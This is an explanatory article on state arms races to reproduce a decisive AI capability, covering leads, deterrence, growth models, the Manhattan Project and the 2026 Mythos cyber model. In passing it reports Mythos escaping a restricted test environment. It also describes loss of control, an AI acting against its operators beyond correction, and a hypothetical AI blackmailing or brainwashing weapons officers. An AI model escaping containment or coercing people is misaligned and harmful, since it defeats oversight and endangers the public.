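# Arms races to reproduce a powerful AI capability first built by one state

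## The situation and the terms used to describe it

An arms race to reproduce an AI capability starts when one state obtains an artificial intelligence system powerful enough to decide its rivalry with other states. The others then hurry to copy it or build an equivalent before the first state can use it against them. Scholars of international relations, AI researchers and government advisers have written about this prospect, mostly with the United States and China in mind. No government was publicly known to have built such a system by December 2026.

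### How the race would unfold

Suppose a government program trains a system that can break into any rival's military networks, or do the work of a hundred thousand weapons engineers. Its rivals learn of the system from an announcement or a spy, or suspect that it exists. They start similar programs or put more money, chips and staff into existing ones. No state then feels able to wait, because the rivals fear that the first state will act before they can counter the system, and the first state sees its advantage shrink as they catch up.

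The state that has the capability first is the leader, and a state trying to reproduce it is a follower. The lead is the time that has passed since the leader was at the follower's current level. People often confuse it with the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. If the leader has just gone from level A to level B in twelve months, and the follower has just reached level A, the lead is twelve months. But the follower might reach level B in four months if it can copy the leader's methods, or in thirty if it has a tenth as many chips.

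A government that has built nothing decisive could still set off an arms race if a rival believed a rumor that it had. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organization RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before the technology arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this uncertainty is hard to resolve because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate.

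### What a follower would have to reproduce

Most of these writers are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The required level of ability varies by author. Rendall and colleagues set it at that of the most competent humans, while contributors to the RAND collection could each choose their own definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

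If AI systems take over the work of designing better AI systems, each generation might speed up the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A fast explosion could turn a lead of a few months into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. Experts dispute whether AI could provide such an advantage.

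In physical terms, a follower needs compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training uses an enormous number of calculations to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would avoid the cost of training and would need only enough compute to run the model.

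### Why this is not an ordinary arms race

The phrase "arms race" recalls the missile buildups of the Cold War, and the comparison is partly right. Missiles accumulate, and no single one is decisive. A state with 800 missiles facing a rival with 1,000 is behind, but it can still do terrible damage, and it may close the gap with next year's budget. A race for a decisive AI capability has a finish line, or at least the people running it believe so. Coming second might then be worth very little, so a state that thinks the finish line is near has a strong reason to move as fast as it can.

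Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the arms-control chapter for Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are so entangled, and often so alike in function, that an inspector would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

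Both kinds of race involve the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. A government may fund AI purely so that nobody can coerce it, while its rival sees an opponent approaching a weapon. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in an AI race. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a state may race and still be overtaken, or the race may bring on a war. The third, loss of control, is new, and means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. A missile can blow up on its launch pad, but it does not act against its crew. If a superintelligent system acted against its operators, the state that won the race would be harmed along with everyone else.

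Commercial competition is an even worse comparison, although the news mostly uses "AI race" in this sense. A company that loses a market loses money, but it can hire the winner's engineers, license the winner's product or move into another business, and courts have authority over both firms. A state that loses to a decisive capability may lose the power to defend itself, with no higher authority to appeal to. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five separate races between the United States and China alone, and a government can be ahead in one and behind in another.

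### Who builds frontier AI in 2026

The imagined race begins with a state program, but in December 2026 companies build the most capable models, and governments fund, restrict and buy from them. President Donald Trump acknowledged the companies' role in a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which attributed the American lead to the "talent and innovation of our AI industry" and to light regulation. The order also lets companies voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, tests the models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models, according to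 heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

China's developers are also companies, but the state backs them more closely. In a joint report of November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as performing near the frontier and their free distribution as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. This is the view of American politicians who want a response, and it concerns dependence on cheap Chinese models rather than a secret program to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

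The American government has influenced this contest most by limiting China's access to computing power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, found in its 2026 report that China still has far less computing power available, mainly because of American export restrictions on advanced chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which cites CNBC, the commission also found that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centers in Malaysia and other countries. The Commerce Department has since issued a rule to block this remote access.

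### American steps toward a state program

The same commission made the most explicit proposal for a state race. Its first recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American project that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

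The plan would therefore have left industry to build the system. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also worked through contracts with companies. His case for urgency illustrates the security dilemma. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought. By that reasoning, the United States should not slow down just because it lacks evidence that China is racing. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he granted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, which did not address whether anyone could control it.

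A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of publication called the evidence for a militarized race "threadbare". The commission also defined AGI inconsistently. In a single sentence, it described AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The second description is closer to superintelligence, and a program aimed at superintelligence might look very different from one aimed at AGI.

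No such program is publicly known two years later. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observed at the time that Congress often does not act on the commission's recommendations. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a different request, for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The commission's newest report, from 18 November 2026, contains 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the main themes.

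The government program most often compared to the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), declares the country to be "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. ExecutiveGov reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the bomb project and the moon landings. The work is more modest than those comparisons suggest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Genesis as a platform for science that joins the supercomputers and data of the Energy Department's national laboratories to AI systems that help run experiments. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) gives the aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*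 (2026) counts 297 projects from the first year.

The Genesis Mission depends on both private companies and federal funding. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD among the companies supplying it. By late November, industry had pledged $2.5 billion, including compute and access to models, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work across three offices at roughly $467.8 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, complained that funding limits its scale. A crash program to build AGI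 would need the laboratories and supercomputers that Genesis is connecting, but Genesis gets its frontier models from the companies.

Trump announced a third step on 4 October 2026, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is a committee whose other members, listed in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it will not operate as a research laboratory. Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high" sounds much like Kuiken's.

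The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force, which serves as the department's contact point with Clayton's task force. The new task force's job includes protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* in the National Law Review. These measures are meant to coordinate policy and guard a lead that companies hold.

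The term "super intelligence" is misleading in US federal documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in most official documents. In a federal paper from late 2026, the term may therefore refer to any AI. A foreign analyst who reads that America is funding "super intelligence" at its nuclear weapons laboratories could easily mistake ordinary AI work for an attempt to build superhuman AI. In a security dilemma, that mistake could lead the analyst's government to speed up its own program.

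### What kinds of evidence exist

No one has observed a state run this race to its end, so the evidence is indirect, and some kinds deserve more weight than others. Formal models treat the race as a game and derive what each player would do. Their conclusions follow exactly from their assumptions, but they can't show whether real governments fit those assumptions. Experiments put people into small artificial races and record what they choose. This tests actual behavior, but volunteers playing for a few dollars are in a very different position from a president. War games place experts or officials in a realistic crisis. They are good for finding options and misunderstandings that no theorist thought of, but a handful of games is too few to estimate how often a given outcome would occur.

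Nuclear history involves real governments and high stakes, but it offers very few cases. It is also an imperfect comparison because bombs need uranium or plutonium, while model weights can be stolen as a file. The partial cases of 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos models, involve frontier AI, but companies fill the role that the theory gives to a state, and the capabilities are not powerful enough to decide a rivalry between great powers.

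Much of the rest is expert argument, and experts can reach opposite conclusions. In Kreps and colleagues, Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period of guesswork. Miles Brundage holds that speed is itself the danger because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. The editors thought the answer would depend on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure, and on whether that pressure would also make rivals less willing to be open with one another. Models and experiments can test parts of the first question. For the second, the record of what rival governments have disclosed to each other is probably a better guide than any model.

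## What the first state to build it would gain

Governments race harder when they expect the winner to gain more. People who favor an all-out race think coming first would settle the rivalry permanently.

A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom uses the term, is one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, so even a state that is the strongest on earth by a wide margin may not have one. The term describes what the holder could do, and a state with such an advantage might choose not to use it.

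### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a large military advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He argues that an intelligence explosion would leave a rival that was only months behind with far less capable AI. He imagines the leader then using billions of automated scientists and engineers for military research and making a century of progress in less than a decade, which would make the rival's forces obsolete.

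Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive a lead in superintelligence could be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring an equally lopsided victory, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

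The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) had already reached similar numbers from older history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that on several occasions since the Industrial Revolution, one great power could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a state needs shrinks in proportion, to between three years and about four months.

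Both writers argue by analogy, and the Gulf War is an awkward choice because the coalition destroyed much of Saddam Hussein's army but left him in power. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and America's later war in Iraq as cases where a far stronger country failed to get the political result it wanted. He also complains that advocates of racing treat separate claims as one. An AI that confers a decisive advantage may be possible in principle even if America can't build it soon. And even if America could, racing might still be a bad bet once rivals react.

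### What a six-month lead amounts to

A short lead can mean a large gap in capability if capability is growing fast. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

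The meaning of a ratio of 64 depends on what is doubling. If the length of task that an AI can complete is doubling, the leader's system can do about three months of work in a single task when the follower's can do only a day's, counting working days. If software efficiency is doubling, the leader can run 64 times as many copies on the same chips. Neither advantage gives the leader 64 times as many submarines or makes it 64 times as likely to win a war.

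Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to translate gains in effective compute, a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms, into gains in ability in an online discussion of that essay. They used the pace of *AI 2027*, a fast scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. Davidson estimated that six months at that pace would multiply effective compute by about a million, doubling it roughly every nine days. He thought this might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and also much smarter, by perhaps twice the gap between a median expert and a top one. That would be an extraordinary advantage, but far less than a millionfold increase in ability.

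The ratio also lasts only as long as the growth does. If both states follow the same curve six months apart and the leader's progress levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the ratio falls to one. The leader has those six months to turn its better software into a more durable advantage.

The leader may find it hard to keep its six-month lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrects his earlier argument, which had treated a stock of secret ideas as a fixed lead in time. Suppose the leader has ten ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains ten new ones a month, mostly from public research. The leader is then a month ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold, the same ten secrets put it only three days ahead. A leader that makes only a small share of the world's progress will therefore see its lead shrink as research speeds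 up. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still pull away. So a lead of months is most dangerous when the explosion happens inside one secretive program, and much less dangerous when progress is spread across many.

### Nuclear weapons and the time it takes to build things

Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for the argument in the case of the United States and China, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities doesn't need to match its rival's army. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but claims that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. He predicts that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage launchers, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

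The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state needs either a first strike that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal or a near-perfect defense. A first strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. A plan with 1,000 steps that must all work, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time. AI could improve the odds at each step, but a president would still be acting on a simulation's estimate of those odds. A first strike that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30, and Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing a podcast on AI and deterrence, notes that even a strike that effective would leave the stakes unchanged.

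The defender would also respond. It could add decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or choose its plans by tossing coins, which no intelligence can predict without the physical details of the toss. If missile defenses became very good, it could deliver bombs some other way. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of worry about American missile defense. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon cites, points out that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in lakes. Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what a small arsenal can do. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither invade it nor persuade it to give up its weapons.

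Delays in procurement and production also limit what a state can gain from a short lead, and its army then has to learn to use the new equipment. Fearon expects the biggest military gains to go to whichever state reorganizes its arms industry best, which is mostly a political problem. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would do the building too. That may be right eventually, but existing factories would have to build the first robot factories, and a lead of a few months could run out before they do.

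Cyberattack is the main exception. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes judging each route to dominance by the materials and time it needs. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, not a laboratory as a bioweapon does, so the leading state could use one within days of training the system that wrote it. Fearon concedes that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications and sensors could greatly help a conventional attack, at least in the short run. He thinks the effect against nuclear forces would be temporary. The victim would restore its systems, so the attacker would have to quickly destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

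Fearon has the stronger argument in this dispute as long as the lead is short and the rival's nuclear forces are well protected. His argument weakens as the imagined AI becomes more powerful, and he admits he doesn't know what could be done about a system that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. It also doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, against which the leading state's conventional and cyber advantages could be decisive.

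### Winning by growing faster

Davidson asks whether the leader could reach a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, simply by becoming most of the world economy. At present, countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. He expects AGI to change this, because a country could invest its output in more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to invest. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output follows

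Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Let one economy start at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.01 and t in years. The first is three times as large as the second after 25 years, six times after 40, and eleven times after 45. In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a stretch of growth before some limit sets in.

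The leading state would need more than half of the world economy to outgrow the rest, because the other states could trade among themselves. The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the others could outgrow it. Davidson thinks it is plausible that the leader could pass half. If AI did for the United States what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, its share would rise to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

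Davidson finds copying a more serious problem. Followers can adopt what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would help them, because most of the world's workers and factories are abroad and companies could make a lot of money selling to them. For example, an American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He acknowledges that this is speculative and that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

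The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a related objection from economic history. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that they were often not the ones that led in inventing it. Spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few top laboratories. On this view, a state could build the best AI in the world and still lose the long-term competition to a rival that used slightly worse AI in every factory and office. AI might weaken this pattern by doing the engineers' work itself. Ding's argument also concerns national power over decades, so it gives governments little reassurance about near-term threats such as cyberattacks.

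Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. He argued that if the leader's economy ran a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still take months or years to dismantle a product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI to help them, but he was assuming AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming they had nothing comparable. Their dispute therefore depends partly on how far behind rivals are, which can be measured, and partly on how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Davidson agreed that a leader could win this way if it came to own more than half the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the software explosion ending, but he was less confident than Kokotajlo that industry could grow so fast.

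### Advantages that last and advantages that expire

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the race has no finish line. Unlike the space race, which ended with a Moon landing, military AI keeps gaining capabilities, and rivals soon copy each one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would change this, because returns usually diminish and progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity. In their view, a temporary lead becomes a lasting victory only if the leader uses it to disable the rival permanently, whether by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation.

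The states and companies ahead in stealth aircraft, and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades because those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. This suggests that a state that used its months ahead to build new industries might keep its advantage far longer than one that only had better software.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern challenges advocates of racing to say what America would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China and China started a crash program as soon as it found out. America could hack or bomb the Chinese program, offer China a share of the technology in exchange for ending the program, or do nothing and enjoy 10% growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern suspects that most advocates have no plan, or have one that no American government would carry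 out. He also rejects the answer "ask the AGIs", since they might well suggest the same few options.

Aschenbrenner proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer its rivals a deal. They would accept limits on building such systems, and America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expects the rivals to accept because they would know they had lost. But they would have to believe that, and if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, China could refuse the deal without being conquered for it. The deal would then be ordinary diplomacy, which America could attempt without winning the race.

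The United States was in a similar position in 1945, when only it had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an installment of an online reading group, Bostrom's readers argued over whether this monopoly had been a decisive strategic advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities immediately and kept building bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry to the Germans, and that a few more ruined cities would not have defeated it. Nobody can settle this now, but even on the first reader's view, the advantage was decisive only if the United States used it at once.

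Many of the AI capabilities in these arguments would be temporary in the same way. A secret way into an enemy's networks works until the enemy closes it, and an ability to track submarines works until the enemy moves them to a lake. Control of most of the world's industry would last much longer. Davidson suggests that a leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

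A government could take the time to negotiate and test its systems if it believed its advantage would last, but if it expected to lose that advantage within the year, it would be under pressure to use it, however cautious it had meant to be. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for bombing the Soviet Union while America still had the advantage, and Gwern grants that this could in theory have preserved America's nuclear supremacy, though it was never going to happen. Rivals can follow the same reasoning, and fear of what the leader might do before its advantage runs out gives them a motive to attack first.

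## How one state's success speeds up the others

A rival that decides against attacking the leader will usually try to copy it, and the leader's success makes copying easier and more urgent. Rivals learn that the capability is possible, which until then was only a theory, and they often learn roughly which method worked. The news also reaches heads of government who had paid little attention before, so a project that had struggled to get funding gets a budget and a deadline.

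A simple calculation separates these effects. A government has reason to fund a program when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the capability is worth to that government and C is the cost. Suppose V is 100 and C is 20, because there are four possible methods and trying each one costs 5. If p is 10%, the expected gain is only 10, and the finance ministry says no. A foreign success might raise p to 80%. A leak about which method worked would cut C to 5. Fear of being the only state without the capability might raise V to 300. The numbers are invented, but in this example any one of the three changes would reverse the decision. So a leader that hides its method but lets its success show may delay its rivals without discouraging them.

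### The bomb race against Germany

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler worried that German scientists would turn it into a weapon. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. The project grew to more than 100,000 workers and cost about $2 billion, and for much of the war its scientists thought they might be behind the Germans.

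The United States was far ahead of Germany in developing an atomic bomb. Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it left the work to a small research effort. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed that December. One reason was that the Germans had given up on using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, partly because of a measurement that impurities had probably spoiled. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from Norway. Fermi used graphite, so news of his result would have given the Germans a reason to try it again.

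In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear work. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of getting one soon. Goudsmit recalled in his memoir that he remarked to an officer that America would no longer have to use its own bomb, and the officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

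Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought only an Allied atomic bomb could deter a German one. He left at the end of 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He later wrote that most of the colleagues who stayed told him they were curious whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan or feared for their careers. Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

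The Manhattan Project began because of a mistaken belief about Germany's progress toward a bomb, and it continued after that belief proved wrong. By then the United States could use the bomb against Japan, and some people were already thinking about the Soviet Union as a rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

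### Stalin after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union already had a bomb project in 1945, and it knew a great deal about the American one. Spies in Britain had been passing on reports since 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied details from Los Alamos. But the project was small. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, that the work was going badly, mainly because he had so little uranium.

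On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put a special committee under Beria in charge of the Soviet bomb project and created a new directorate to build the industry it needed. Kurchatov's work now had priority for people and materials in a country ruined by war. The bombing showed Stalin that the weapon worked and that the Americans would use it, but it added little to his information about methods, because he had known the main facts for years. Beria had suspected that some of the intelligence was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money, and Hiroshima ended that suspicion.

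Stalin would probably have put more into the Soviet atomic bomb project even without Hiroshima, because by August 1945 he could spare some of the factories he had needed to fight Germany in 1944. But he issued the decree expanding the project two weeks after the bombing, which suggests that the bombing determined its timing and scale.

The American government also helped other states choose a method. Less than a week after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that left out how to build the weapon but described which ways of making the nuclear material had worked. Soviet scientists soon had a translation.

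The clearest example of how much proof alone can help comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was a nuclear bomb, and he gave his colleagues an estimate of the uranium required that was far too high. Eight days later he gave them a lecture that explained the bomb roughly correctly, with a much lower figure. He had no laboratory and worked only from the news and some newspaper reports, though historians still argue about how much he had already worked out during the war. The example is also limited because Heisenberg only had to redo a calculation, while Kurchatov had to find uranium for the Soviet bomb.

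### A company's success in April 2026

The closest case in AI so far involves a private company, the American developer Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected companies access for defensive work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it a step up from earlier systems, which independently confirmed Anthropic's basic claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to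 finish.

A private company, Anthropic, built Mythos, and it was in a dispute with the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. The article also cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos during the dispute. An American president who wanted to use this capability against China would have had to resolve the dispute first or turn to another company.

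Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that fast. A foreign intelligence officer could easily have missed the official's account, and would then have had a much more alarming picture of what Mythos could do.

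### How China reacted

The first reactions in the Chinese technology press were fairly calm. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, described the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem" and reported that few commentators doubted Anthropic's claims. One outlet for startup founders was gloomier, arguing that if American companies stopped selling their best models, Chinese laboratories could no longer learn from them by distillation and would struggle even to find out how the models worked. On that view, rivals knew from Mythos that the capability was possible, but could learn less about the method than they had from earlier models.

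Security officials took it more seriously. In August, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes (*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, The Business Times). In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

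The bluntest argument for a race came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360. In June he presented two tools, one to find flaws and one to defend against attacks, and called the first "China's version of Mythos". He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses while Chinese firms had nothing comparable, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as saying that nuclear war never came because both sides had the bomb, and that China therefore needed an equivalent deterrent.

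Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after being hit. A tool that finds software flaws doesn't guarantee this, because the other side may fix the flaws first, so the comparison is weak in that respect. Zhou also had security tools to sell. But he sits on China's top political advisory body, and his fear doesn't depend on the nuclear analogy, because a state is worse off if a rival can search its systems for flaws and it can't do so itself, whatever the rival intends.

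The most direct evidence that Mythos changed what China did is a September report by the Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint (2026), that Beijing "responded with alarm" and pushed domestic companies to match the technology. The report cites no order, budget or deadline, so this is much weaker evidence than the record of Stalin's decree. Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build such a model anyway, and some were already moving in that direction. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's models, told an audience of officials and investors in March, before the Mythos announcement, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Mythos probably raised the priority of cyber work, but nobody can say by how many months it brought the Chinese models forward.

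### Which Chinese claims held up

Zhou said his tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. The Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%, and Reuters could not verify either number. He said Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic capability, but that 360 made up for this by combining them with security data and automated tools.

The developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came closer to matching the model itself. Its co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That month Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew attention for finding security bugs. Researchers at the security company Semgrep found that, with extra prompting, both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at this task, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos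 level performance*. Because Opus 4.8 is an American model on general sale, the result may reflect the choice of test as much as China's progress. Mallett (2026) nevertheless announced in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that China had "finally caught up".

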